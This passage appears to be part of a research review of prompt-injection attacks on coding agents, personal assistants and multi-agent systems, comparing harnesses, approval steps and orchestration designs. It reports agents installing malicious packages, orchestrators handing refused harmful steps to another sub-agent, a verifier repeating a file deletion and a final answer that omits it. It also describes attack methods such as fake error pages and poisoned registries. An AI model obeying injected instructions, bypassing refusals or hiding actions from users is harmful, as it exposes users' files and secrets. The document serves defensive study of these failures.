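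More attacks may fail before the first step with newer models. *ANGLER* (2026) measured how often web agents engaged with injected page content and how often they achieved the attacker's goal. With pop-ups, GPT-4o engaged in 83.3% of cases and achieved the goal in 42.3%, so many attacks stopped partway. For each of the four kinds of attack built into the page, GPT-6.1 Sol engaged in at most 5.4% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in at most 2.3%. But direct prompt injection succeeded in about a third of cases against both models, so even current models need controls in the software.

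## Do approval steps and system prompts in finished products decide the outcome?

A developer who uses LangChain has to add any approval step themselves, but the vendor of a finished coding agent has already decided which commands need approval and what the system prompt says about security. Researchers can test how much these choices matter by running the same model in two products and giving it the same attack.

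Bagmar and Saraf (2026) did this in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* with agents that set up software projects. The user had just downloaded a project and asked the agent to read its files and install the packages (ready-made code that other programs use) it needed. The attacker had changed only the project's own files, so that an ordinary-looking installation step fetched a package from the wrong registry (a server that distributes packages), a package with the wrong name, or a version with a known security flaw.

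Installing a package or using it for the first time can run its code with the user's permissions, so an agent that installs the attacker's package has usually done everything the attacker needed in one step. Bagmar and Saraf counted an attack as caught only if the agent avoided the package or warned the user before installing it.

They tried twelve attack scenarios on nine combinations of model and harness, using Claude Code, GitHub's Copilot CLI, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Cursor. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each ran in both Claude Code and Copilot CLI. The table gives the runs in which they caught six kinds of attack:

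| Attack | Opus in Claude Code | Opus in Copilot | Sonnet in Claude Code | Sonnet in Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted registry at a local address | 10/10 | 9/30 | 3/10 | 0/10 |
| Untrusted registry at an outside address | 10/10 | 10/10 | 0/10 | 10/10 |
| Settings file that redirects installation | 10/10 | 9/10 | 10/10 | 0/10 |
| Registry hidden in the list of packages | 10/10 | 3/10 | 3/10 | 0/10 |
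| Plausible wrong package names | 60/60 | 60/60 | 37/60 | 55/60 |
| Version with a known flaw | 0/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 |

Neither Claude Code nor Copilot had the higher detection rate in every case. Opus caught the local registry in every Claude Code run but in fewer than a third of Copilot runs. Sonnet caught the outside registry in every Copilot run and in no Claude Code runs. When a settings file redirected the installation, Sonnet caught the attack in every Claude Code run and in no Copilot runs.

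Splits like these are very unlikely to be due to chance. If the harness made no difference, a result as uneven as 10 of 10 against 9 of 30 would have a probability of about 0.0001. But the registry and settings attacks each used a single project, so the repeated runs measure how reliably an agent handles that project, not how it would handle others. The test of wrong names is broader, with three runs for each of 20 packages.

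The local registry is also a debatable test, because developers often run a registry on their own machine for legitimate reasons. Bagmar and Saraf left it out of a later experiment on prompts for this reason. The poisoned settings file also pointed to a local address, so Sonnet's failures on these two attacks in Copilot may share a cause.

### A warning that comes too late

A model's suspicion protects the user only if it stops or changes a tool call before that call runs. Suppose an agent installs a package, finishes the set-up and then mentions in its summary that the package looked odd. The warning may be accurate, but the attacker's code may already have run, so all the user can do is clean up.

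Across all nine combinations, agents tried to install a wrongly named package in 91 runs, and in 68 of these they flagged or corrected the name afterwards. With flawed versions, Opus never declined to install the package but named the flaw afterwards in 28 of 30 runs in Claude Code and 15 of 30 in Copilot. A late warning about a flawed version still has some value, because the flaw does no harm until somebody exploits it, but it would be useless for a package that steals passwords during installation.

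The models were often capable of recognizing the attack and stopping earlier. In one test, Sonnet installed the malicious package from the local registry in all 10 runs. When the user then asked for a quick security review of what the agent had installed, Sonnet identified the package as malicious every time.

Before Opus refused to install a package from the local registry, it downloaded the package, unpacked it and read the code. It found a routine that searched for secrets such as keys and tokens and sent them to another address. This check takes extra calls, which the model has to make before installing. Bagmar and Saraf argue that Claude Code gives the model a chance to make them, because it normally shows a command for approval before running it. In their tests, Copilot ran commands immediately and reported afterwards.

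This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the checkpoint's effect. All runs were non-interactive, so nobody could review and reject a command. The experiment didn't test Claude Code with the checkpoint switched off, and the two products also differ in their system prompts and other features. A pause can help a suspicious model act in time, but it doesn't make a model suspicious. Sonnet had the same checkpoint and still installed the package from the outside registry in all 10 runs, while Opus sometimes refused in Copilot without one.

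### A security prompt covers what it names

Bagmar and Saraf attribute Copilot's success against the outside registry to its more security-oriented system prompt, which they say led the models to treat an unfamiliar internet domain, but not a local address, as a warning sign. They didn't remove the prompt to confirm this, but a separate experiment in Codex shows that security instructions can have a narrow effect.

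In one test, three OpenAI models each ran five times at every level of increasingly detailed instructions, which were placed before the user's request. Without an instruction, the models never detected the registry hidden in the package list. The detection rate was 33% with a general reminder to be careful, 87% with an instruction to verify package names and sources, and 93% with a detailed rule about untrusted registries.

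None of these instructions helped with a flawed version, which the agents installed every time. Sonnet caught the problem in 10 of 10 runs when told to check versions for known flaws, compared with 2 of 10 without that instruction. The model needed a prompt that named the right danger, and a vendor can't list every danger in advance. The experiment also used fixed attacks, whereas an attacker who controls the project's documentation could add a reassuring explanation for whatever the prompt tells the model to distrust.

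### Who reviews the command?

An approval step usually depends on a person, and Claude Code users accept 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users who see many prompts stop reading them closely.

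Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real user, so they may have been less careful.

These rates put a rough limit on how much approval could protect the user in the poisoned-report example. If the harness asked before each of the attacker's three steps and the user rejected each with a probability of 13.6%, the attack would succeed in 0.864³, or about 65%, of runs. With a 5% chance of rejection, it would succeed in about 86%. The real success rates would probably be higher, because someone who approves one step is likely to approve the next, and a request to read a file looks less alarming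 than an openly dangerous command.

Users examine plans more closely than individual commands, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval compared with 3% of the commands. They may reject a plan because it is a poor way to do the task, so the difference doesn't prove that they would spot an attack. But it fits the earlier argument that an attack is easier to recognise when all its steps are visible together.

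Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, uses a classifier to review each tool call. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. If it blocks three calls in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user, which limits how long a hijacked agent can keep trying other methods.

Anthropic also commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex carried out the attack in 19.03% of runs with full access and 5.83% with Codex's own automatic review. This is the most direct evidence that approval can change the outcome, because the model and the product stayed the same. Recent Claude models in Claude Code carried out the attack in an average of 0.09% of runs without checks and in none with auto mode. These models already resisted nearly all the attacks without checks, so the test could hardly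 show any benefit from the review.

Anthropic paid for and published the comparison, which favours its own products. Trajectory Labs kept the scenarios hidden from Anthropic and had developed them against an older Claude model, so they weren't designed to defeat OpenAI's models. Auto mode also scans tool results for injected instructions, so its effect doesn't come from approval alone. OpenAI has since released a new version of its review, which could change the Codex result.

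Some users also change a product's default settings, so an experiment on the defaults provides little evidence about those users. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. Nearly half of its active command-line users had created rules that let some commands run without asking, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command.

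### An 8.6-point gap between personal assistants

Personal assistants such as OpenClaw can access a user's files, email and accounts, which gives an attacker more places to hide an instruction. *CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 120 test cases set in five professions, including finance, law and healthcare. The injected instruction arrived in a skill file (instructions that the agent loads), an email from a trusted colleague or a web page. The attack came after more than 40 turns of ordinary conversation, when the agent was in the middle of an established task.

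Wei and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three harnesses and counted an attack as successful only if the agent completed the harmful action. They ran each case three times and recorded the majority outcome.

| Harness | Skill file | Email | Web page | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 55.0% | 45.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| Nanobot | 50.0% | 62.5% | 33.3% | 48.6% |
| NemoClaw | 58.3% | 58.3% | 20.8% | 45.8% |

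They conclude that the harness alone moved the success rate by 8.6 percentage points and changed which channel worked best. The samples are too small to support either conclusion. The total of 2,520 runs implies 120 cases per harness, or 40 per channel, but Nanobot's percentages can't come from 40 cases. They fit 24 cases per channel, which would make its overall result 35 of 72, compared with 48 of 120 for OpenClaw.

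The 95% confidence interval for the difference then runs from about 6 points in Nanobot's favour to 23 points in OpenClaw's. If the harnesses were equally safe, a gap at least this large would still appear in roughly a quarter of experiments, or almost one in five with 120 cases per harness. Comparing the harnesses case by case could be more precise. Without that comparison, detecting a true gap of this size with 80% power would take about 520 cases per harness.

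The difference in leading channel between the frameworks rests on even fewer cases. Email led skill files by 15 cases to 12 in Nanobot, while skill files led email by 22 to 18 in OpenClaw. The difference between models is much clearer. In OpenClaw, attacks succeeded in 75.0% of cases with GPT-5.1, 35 percentage points more than with Sonnet 4.6.

NemoClaw runs OpenClaw in a sandbox that restricts network access and isolates files, yet the attack success rate was no lower. One likely reason is that an attack could count as successful if it got a secret into an email draft, which a network restriction doesn't prevent. If a person had to approve the message before it was sent, the user might still be safe. The test therefore doesn't show that the sandbox failed to restrict network access or isolate files.

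### How much comes from the test itself?

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how the software around a model affects its behavior, with a much larger sample but no attacker. The benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and whether a model refuses the right requests. The results therefore concern safety in general, not resistance to injected instructions.

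Gringras tested six models in four setups. In the baseline, the model answered directly. In the ReAct version, the model had three simple tools, such as a calculator. In the multi-agent version, a second copy of the model criticised the answer before the first copy revised it. The map-reduce version split each question into parts, answered them separately and combined the answers. The experiment produced 60,112 scored answers.

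| Set-up | Safe answers | Change in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75.9% | | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 | −1.2 to −0.2 |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | −0.8 | −1.5 to −0.2 |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 | −8.1 to −6.4 |

Before collecting the data, Gringras decided to treat any change within 2 points as too small to matter. On average, only map-reduce had a larger effect, and much of it arose because, on multiple-choice questions, the calls that worked on the separate parts rarely received the answer options. When Gringras restored the options for 200 questions on bias and truthfulness, four of the five models tested recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss. The fifth, Llama 4 Maverick, recovered none. The restored prompts also told the model to consider the options, so that instruction may account for some of the recovery.

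Scores differed by question format even without map-reduce. In a separate experiment, five models answered 220 questions both as multiple choice and in their own words. The open-ended versions scored 4.8 points higher for bias, 5.7 for truthfulness and 19.6 for sycophancy. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the others, so the gaps reflect both format and scoring method. In the main experiment, the choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 0.5% for the set-up around the model.

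Some individual models also changed much more than the small averages suggest. With map-reduce, Claude Opus 4.6's rate of non-sycophantic answers fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4's rose by 18.8 points, while the average change across the five models tested for sycophancy was only 0.4 points.

Gringras also varied the instructions while keeping the number of model calls the same. Strong instructions to check for bias reduced accuracy on the bias questions by 2.3 points (Opus 4.6) to 22.0 points (Mistral Large 2). Models more often answered that they couldn't tell, even when the passage contained the answer. Similar instructions to look for misconceptions improved truthfulness in every model. These results support testing a security prompt on legitimate work as well as attacks, because a prompt that makes a model more careful in one respect can make it less accurate in another.

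### The result belongs to the pair

The effect of changing the harness depended on the model and the registry, which statisticians call an interaction. Moving from Claude Code to Copilot helped Sonnet against the outside registry but made no difference to Opus, and it hurt Opus against the local registry. A single safety score for each harness could not predict all these results, just as an average over models hid Llama 4 Maverick's large differences between libraries.

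*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of interaction across 406 tasks, three harnesses and five models. The researchers planted credentials in the agent's workspace and checked whether they leaked, for example into outgoing messages or logs. Replacing OpenClaw with SeClaw, a version with extra defences, cut the attack success rate against GPT-5.4 from 70% to 22%. The rate against Claude Opus 4.6 was near 22% in every harness, so SeClaw made almost no difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro became easier to attack with SeClaw, both through injected instructions and through tampering with the agent's saved memory and settings.

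A fall of 48 points over 406 tasks is far too large to be noise. But injected instructions are only one of the four kinds of attack in the total, and part of SeClaw's advantage comes from leaving out features that attackers could use, such as plugins bundled with skills. A user who needs those features would have to choose between them and the protection.

Whether an attack succeeds depends as much on the attack as on the model. *CARI* (2026) attacks coding agents while they run. Moving GPT-5.4-mini from a minimal agent to Codex lowered the attack success rate from 84.7% to 61.3%, and moving Claude Sonnet 4.5 from the same minimal agent to Claude Code lowered it from 98.0% to 58.7%. Some attacks still succeeded every time in both products, while the success rates of others fell to zero. The attacks whose success rates fell most contained openly suspicious commands or file paths, so the products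 may have blocked them because of their wording rather than their goal.

Some patterns carry over between products. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) tested poisoned code repositories in Codex, OpenCode and Claude Code. In every combination, attacks succeeded most often when the user asked the agent to run the project's tests, and different phrasings of the user's request, ranked by attack success, kept a similar order. A developer can therefore learn from one product which tasks are likely to be risky in another, even though the success rates differ.

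In that study, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant combination, and Codex with GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 was the least resistant. Claude Code also did better than Codex in the Trajectory Labs test and against most of the registry attacks. But all three comparisons used Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex, so they can't show whether the model or the harness caused the difference. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to run the same models in both harnesses against several kinds of attack.

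## Do several agents working together stop an injected instruction or spread it?

Many agent products now divide a task among several agents. An orchestrator breaks the user's request into parts and delegates each part to a sub-agent, which has its own instructions, tools and context. The sub-agent does its part and returns a report, which the orchestrator reads before deciding what to delegate next.

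Suppose the poisoned report goes to a system with three sub-agents: one reads documents, one opens local files and one sends email. The document agent finds the attacker's instruction in the report. If it leaves the instruction out of its summary, the attack ends. But it may tell the orchestrator that it can't finish the summary until someone sends an encoded copy of a certain file to a certain address. The orchestrator then asks the file agent to encode the file and the email agent to send the copy.

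With each handover, the request loses more of its origin:

| Agent | What it reads | Where the request seems to come from |
|---|---|---|
| Document agent | The report, with the instruction in it | Whoever wrote the report |
| Orchestrator | The document agent's account | Its own sub-agent |
| File agent | A request to read and encode a file | The orchestrator |
| Email agent | A request to send some text to an address | The orchestrator |

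Models are trained to give a tool's output less weight than a user's message, but this does little for the email agent, because the attacker's request reaches it as its assigned task. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes this as laundering the attacker's request and calls the sub-agent a "confused deputy", a computer security term for a program that an attacker tricks into misusing its authority. The forged delegations exploited the same weakness in all four of Lazer and colleagues' systems before the researchers added checks.

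### A second opinion or another route

Each extra agent that reads an injected instruction might recognise the attack and refuse. But an orchestrator's job is to finish the task despite setbacks, so it may treat a refusal like a tool failure and give the work to another agent.

Suppose *k* agents could each carry out the attacker's step, and each would accept it with probability *a*. If a single refusal stops the task, the attack needs all of them to accept. If the orchestrator keeps asking until one agrees, it needs only one:

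*P*(all accept) = *a*ᵏ

*P*(at least one accepts) = 1 − (1 − *a*)ᵏ

With three agents and an invented *a* of 0.5, the attack succeeds in 12.5% of runs under the first rule and 87.5% under the second. These figures assume the agents decide independently. Agents that run the same model will often make the same decision, which would bring both figures closer to 50%.

Real orchestrators fall between these rules. In *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting*, Arora, Joel and colleagues (2025) gave harmful tasks to teams of GPT-4o agents and had another model classify each run. In one LangGraph run, a sub-agent refused a request, and the orchestrator passed it to a second sub-agent, which carried it out. In every test, the system ignored a sub-agent's refusal or warning in fewer than 5% of runs.

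In a test with requests for harmful code, sub-agents raised no objection in most runs. On Magentic-One, a design from Microsoft, they stopped 8.96% of runs and objected in another 4.69%, where the system ignored them. Magentic-One therefore overrode about a third of the objections, compared with about 9% on LangGraph. The users in this test asked for the harmful code themselves, so the shares may differ for injected instructions.

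In Arora and colleagues' tests on harmful web tasks, Magentic-One and LangGraph differed mainly in their orchestrators. LangGraph's stopped 52% of runs itself, compared with 3% for Magentic-One's. Once the orchestrator had gone ahead, sub-agents stopped about a third of runs on both frameworks. Arora and colleagues also argue that Magentic-One hides harmful aims by delegating one action at a time, such as clicking a button. These results give that argument little support, because LangGraph delegates larger pieces of work and its sub-agents stopped runs about as often.

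### A false error message on a web page

Triedman and colleagues tested whether hostile text on a web page could make a system of several agents run an attacker's program. The user asked the system to open a web page and describe its contents. The page displayed a fake error message with instructions to download and open another file to get access. That file led the system to try to run a program that would give the attacker remote control of the user's computer. The researchers had altered the agent that runs code to record the attempt and stop just before running the program.

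They tested three ways of choosing the next agent in AutoGen. Magentic-One has a central orchestrator that keeps a written record of progress, Selector has an orchestrator without that record, and Round-Robin lets the agents take turns in a fixed order. They also tested the default set-up in CrewAI and the Data Interpreter in MetaGPT, another multi-agent framework. The table gives the share of runs in which the system tried to run the attacker's program, with about 60 runs planned for each combination:

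| Set-up | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

The paper's own averages, from 45% to 64%, don't match these figures. The Round-Robin row averages 77%, for example, but the paper gives 58%.

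Round-Robin had the highest attack success rate of the three AutoGen set-ups with three of the four models. It has no orchestrator to deceive, so passing text from agent to agent was enough for the attack to work. The frameworks are harder to compare because the researchers reworded the attack for each, and CrewAI's version had one step fewer. Within MetaGPT, the rate with GPT-4o fell from 90% to 8% when the false error was in a local file instead of on a web page.

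When a user openly asked for the same remote connection, systems running GPT-4o never made it. Standard injected instructions that bluntly demanded the connection succeeded in at most 1% of runs. Triedman and colleagues conclude that their attack differs from ordinary prompt injection because it exploits the coordination between agents. But the false error also gave the model a reason to comply that was related to the user's task, and injections worded that way also worked better in Lazer and colleagues' tests. Nobody gave the same false error to a single agent with the same tools, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the danger came from splitting the work among agents.

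A longer attack on CrewAI succeeded less often. The system had to collect personal information about the user, then download a script and use it to send that information out. With GPT-4o in every role, the web version of this theft succeeded in 27% of runs, compared with 62% for the remote-control program. Some of the failed runs may have collected the information without sending it, but the researchers counted only completed thefts.

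### Refusals that did not hold

In some of these runs, the system ran harmful code after one of its agents had objected. In an AutoGen run, a file contained a blunt demand for a remote connection, and the coding agent warned the user not to comply. The executor then gave its standard reply that it had found no code and needed some. The file-reading agent wrote an example of the dangerous command, labelled it as something not to execute, and the executor ran it. The executor ran any code it found in the conversation, so the harm occurred even though no agent had decided to obey the attacker.

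In one CrewAI run, the system judged that running the attacker's file might be unsafe, so it created and read a harmless dummy file instead. The dummy didn't contain what the user had asked for, so the system went back and ran the attacker's file. In several other CrewAI runs, the coding agent wrote warnings into the code but reported success to the orchestrator, which told it to proceed. Triedman and colleagues don't report how often such cases occurred.

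Newer orchestrators can also work around a refusal. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested 16 combinations of model and harness, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Each orchestrator had four sub-agents. Three served the user, and the researchers secretly gave the fourth a risky goal, such as ignoring danger or pursuing the attacker's aim. In one run with Kimi K2.6, the user asked to add an unknown entry to the computer's network settings, and a sub-agent refused. The orchestrator then asked a second sub-agent to inspect and apply the change, and it did.

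When one sub-agent contradicted the risky advice, the orchestrator still acted on that advice in 72.0% of cases on average. The researchers had planted a bad adviser in each team, so the figure is not an estimate of how often ordinary teams fail.

Consulting more sub-agents improved the orchestrator's judgement more than the final outcome. In tasks where at least one sub-agent gave unsafe advice, consulting all four reduced how often the orchestrator adopted that advice from 63.8% to 33.5%. The share of tasks in which the risk reached the final state fell by only about five percentage points, from 28.6%. The timing of the orchestrator's corrections may explain part of this difference. The risk reached the final state in 13.4% of tasks when the orchestrator corrected its course before the first action, compared with 56.5% when it did so afterwards.

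### A verifier that repeated the attack

A common safeguard is to have one agent do the work and another check it. Mao and colleagues describe a run in which both agents carried out the attack. The user wanted advice on Python programming from a local web page, which also contained an instruction to delete a file. Minimax M3, running in a coding harness called Pi, orchestrated four sub-agents, which all ran the smaller Minimax M2.5.

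The worker opened the page, deleted the file and returned the programming advice. The verifier opened the same page to check the worker's answer. It confirmed the title, headings and topics, and also followed the instruction to delete the file. The orchestrator accepted both reports, and its final answer gave the advice without mentioning the deletion.

Only one of the four sub-agents had a secret goal, so at least one of the worker and the verifier obeyed the page without having one. The verifier was as exposed to the attack as the worker because it read the same hostile text, ran the same model and could also delete files. It also checked only whether the advice was correct, which it was. A verifier without permission to change files could not have repeated the deletion, and one that compared the folder before and after the task could have noticed the missing file.

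This is a single case, chosen to illustrate a type of failure, so it doesn't show how often that failure happens. Counting the agents that complied can be a misleading way to measure harm. Here, two agents complied fully with the attacker, but the user lost only one file.

### Following a marker from agent to agent

*Kill-Chain Canaries* (Wang, 2026) tracked injected instructions through 950 runs, including harmless controls, to find out where they stop. Each instruction told the agent to send a report to the attacker and carried a marker, a unique string of characters. In the relay test, one agent read a poisoned web page and wrote a summary to shared memory, and a second agent read the summary and sent a report. The software recorded whether the marker reached the first agent (exposure), the memory (persistence), the second agent (relay) and an outgoing message (execution).

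Two other tests used a single agent, with the instruction either already in its memory or in a tool's result. The table shows the runs in which the marker reached an outgoing message. The last column also includes a fourth test, in which the agent had to raise its own permissions first and almost never did.

| Model | Already in memory | In a tool's result | Relayed by another agent | All tests |
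|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 12/12 | 8/8 | 8/8 | 53% |
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | 0/24 | 8/8 | 8/8 | 25% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0/36 | 0/36 | 3/20 | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0/20 | 0/20 | 0/20 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0/20 | 0/20 | 0/20 | 0% |

All the models received the instruction every time, so the differences arose later. No attacks on the two Claude models succeeded in 164 runs. In their 40 relay runs, the first agent left the marker out of its summary, so the second agent never received it. GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek copied the marker into the summary every time.

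A marker shows whether a piece of text survived, which is not quite the same as whether an agent obeyed. The run would have counted as executed if the second agent had sent the right person a report that quoted the summary with the marker in it. If the first agent had rephrased the instruction and left out the marker, the run would have counted as clean.

DeepSeek's rate was 0% when the instruction was already in memory and 100% when it came in a tool's result, so testing only one channel would have been misleading. Wang suggests that DeepSeek gives less weight to stored records than to live results. But in the relay test, the second DeepSeek agent also read the instruction from memory, and the marker reached an outgoing message in all eight runs, so a general tendency to discount memory can't explain the result. The first agent's summary may have made the instruction look more legitimate.

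A small follow-up with poisoned PDF files also offers weak evidence that an agent's resistance depends on which model passes the text on, though each pairing had only three runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 had resisted all 20 instructions placed directly in its memory, but it carried out the injected instruction in 2 of 3 runs when GPT-4o mini wrote the summary. When both agents ran GPT-4o mini, the model passed on an instruction placed in visible PDF text every time but never executed it. When DeepSeek wrote the summary, GPT-4o mini executed the instruction in all 3 runs. Wang thinks DeepSeek copied the instruction word for word while GPT-4o mini softened it.

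### Newer agents and forged records

By late 2026, explicit injected instructions worked poorly against the leading coding agents. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) tested Claude Code and Codex with their own sub-agents, and such instructions failed in every setting tried. Forged records worked much better. Wang and Mannby placed them among genuine files about fictional events, then asked a question with two possible answers. Each forgery had two warning signs: it was older than the record it supposedly corrected, and it lacked a catalogue line that every genuine record had.

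When Claude Opus 5 searched the files itself in Claude Code, the most elaborate set of forgeries misled it in 1 of 180 runs. When it had to delegate the search to the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5, it gave the forged answer in 75 runs, but with a second Opus 5 as the sub-agent, it never did. Delegation by itself therefore did little harm, and the danger came from having a weaker model read the files.

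Opus noticed the missing catalogue line in all 180 runs when it read the forgery itself, but Haiku's reports mentioned it in only 96. When the report mentioned this warning sign, 21 of 96 runs ended with the forged answer, compared with 54 of the other 84. Haiku may have left it out in the harder cases, so the omission may not explain the whole difference. In a separate simulation, the final agent gave the wrong answer in about 96% of runs when it received only a corrupted agent's report, and in none when it also received the original source.

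The paper's title overstates the result. Haiku gave the forged answer in 136 of 180 runs when it worked alone, so having Opus in charge cut the errors by almost half. The errors were also wrong answers rather than harmful actions, though a forged record of a supplier's bank details could lead an agent to pay an attacker even if the record contained no instruction.

### A 31% success rate between agents

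In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) report that injection between agents succeeded in 31% of attempts. They built a system of six agents to analyse financial documents and tried four kinds of attack through the agents' messages, 50 times each. Success rates ranged from 26%, for messages that made an agent delegate work outside its normal route, to 36%, for instructions hidden in another agent's reply. An attack counted as successful if an agent did something outside its permitted scope, so the 31% figure combines partial and full compliance.

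The rate is also a high estimate for typical models, because the researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B and reported only the highest result for each attack. Measured the same way, instructions in tool results succeeded in 43% of attempts. The agents were less likely to obey one another than to obey outside content, which suggests that a request doesn't always gain authority when another agent passes it on.

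An attacker who can only plant a document may have to succeed twice, first with the agent that reads it and then with the agent that the first one messages. If the 31% rate applies once the attacker controls the first agent, and the two stages are independent, the combined rate is 0.43 × 0.31, or about 13%.

When Paul and Nandy had agents sign their messages and attach a record of where the content came from, the rate at which injected instructions spread between agents fell to 2.8%. Against a hijacked agent, the record matters more than the signature, because that agent can still sign its own messages.

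### Whose compliance counts?

Splitting the work among several agents could produce more partial compliance, since one agent may do its part of the attack while another refuses. Arora and colleagues provide the most direct test, because they separated runs in which the agents took harmful actions but didn't finish the task from runs in which they finished it. They tested both injected instructions placed inside the user's prompt and direct requests from the user for harmful code.

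| Design | Injection, unfinished | Injection, finished | Harmful code, unfinished | Harmful code, finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 12.0% | 81.5% | 9.9% | 62.5% |
| Magentic-One | 4.2% | 92.5% | 9.3% | 83.7% |
| OpenAI Agents, with orchestrator | 9.4% | 70.7% | 23.3% | 69.8% |
| LangGraph, with orchestrator | 1.1% | 75.6% | 34.9% | 52.8% |
| LangGraph, without orchestrator | 10.1% | 84.0% | 40.7% | 24.5% |
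| Swarm, without orchestrator | 1.0% | 99.0% | 19.6% | 73.0% |

For injected instructions, all five multi-agent designs left fewer attacks unfinished than the single agent did, and three of them completed more attacks. For harmful code, four of the five left more attacks unfinished than the single agent did. So splitting the work among agents doesn't reliably turn full compliance into partial compliance, at least with GPT-4o, and the result depends on both the design and the task.

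The answer also depends on whether an experimenter scores each agent or the whole system. *OMNI-LEAK* (2026) describes an attack in which an instruction in a public database hijacks the agent that runs database searches. That agent retrieves private data and gets the orchestrator to have a third agent email the data to the attacker. Each agent performs only part of the attack, so scoring each agent separately could show several cases of partial compliance, even though the system as a whole complied fully.

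In the poisoned-report example, the email agent never sees the injected instruction. It does what its orchestrator asks, so a test of that agent alone might find nothing wrong. If it refuses, the system has still complied partly, because the file agent has already read and encoded the secret. To judge the harm, an experimenter has to score the whole system, then use each agent's record to find where the attack could have stopped.

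An agent can also spread an attack without carrying out any of its steps. When GPT-4o mini copied the PDF instruction into shared memory and the second agent ignored it, neither did what the attacker asked. But the instruction stayed in memory, where another agent could read it later.

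## Is a half-completed attack less harmful?

Scoring a whole system shows how far an attack got, but not how much harm it did. Suppose the agent in the poisoned-report example reads the secret file, then writes the summary without carrying out the rest of the attack. Whether the user is much better off than if the agent had complied fully depends on which step causes the harm and what happens afterwards.

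### What the user gains when an agent stops

When an attacker wants a secret, nearly all the harm comes from the last step, when the agent sends the secret to the attacker. Before that, the secret has only passed through the model's context and perhaps the logs of the company that runs the model. If it is a password, the user can still change it before the attacker sees it.

*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example. An attacker asks an agent to compress an important file into an archive, then delete the original as a duplicate, and finally delete all archives to free up space. If the agent stops after the second request, the user still has a copy.

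An agent can also limit the harm by carrying out a safer version of the request. Li and colleagues tested several safety prompts against an automated attacker, then gave the attacker the exact wording of each prompt and repeated the tests. Attacks then succeeded 7 to 10 percentage points less often, because the attacker's attempts to argue around the prompt gave the agent new reasons for suspicion. In roughly 40% to 50% of the cases where the attack no longer worked, the agent partly complied but changed the final call to make it safe.

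When a hijacked agent stops early, people also have time to respond. If opening a protected file triggers an alarm, a company can replace the secret inside before anyone steals it. Even without an alarm, the tool log records that the agent opened the file.

But a log protects the user only if somebody reads it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes a competition in which 34 of the 41 scenarios required the agent's final reply to conceal the attack. Contestants still succeeded 8,648 times across all 41. Users can often open a record of the agent's tool calls, but the organisers argue that these are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. A half-completed attack could go unnoticed for the same reason, especially if the agent also produces the summary the user wanted.

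### When the damage comes first

If an injected instruction is to delete a project and then post a message about it, an agent that stops after the first step has already done the damage. The attacker chooses the order of the steps and can put the harmful one first if they expect the agent to stop early.

Some attacks have parts that do harm on their own. In one test in *AgentDojo* (2024), the injected instruction was to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to the attacker. Models often did only one of the two. An experimenter who required both would record a failed attack, but the user would still have either an expensive booking or a privacy breach.

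A secret that the agent has read but not sent can still leak later. It stays in the context, so a second injected instruction, perhaps in another document, could make the agent send it in one step. If the agent saves the secret in its memory, the risk continues after the session ends. The agents in *AgentTell* often revealed private facts from an earlier task even though the user had told them not to.

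A half-finished change can also leave a system in a worse state than before. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on the coding agent Devin that used two web pages. The first page led Devin to start a web server that shared its files. The second led it to open that server to the public internet and reveal the address. If Devin had never reached the second page, the server would still have been running, and other programs on the machine could perhaps have read the files. Rollback, which undoes completed steps, could remove the server but couldn't reverse the exposure of any files already read.

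### Putting weights on the steps

The harm done by a half-completed attack depends on when in the attack the harm occurs. In the invented three-step attack from earlier, suppose an agent that stops after the first step does 1 unit of harm, one that stops after the second does 2, and one that finishes does 10. These numbers fit the theft of a secret, where most of the harm comes at the end. If the attack starts with a deletion, the harm might be 10 whichever step the agent stops after.

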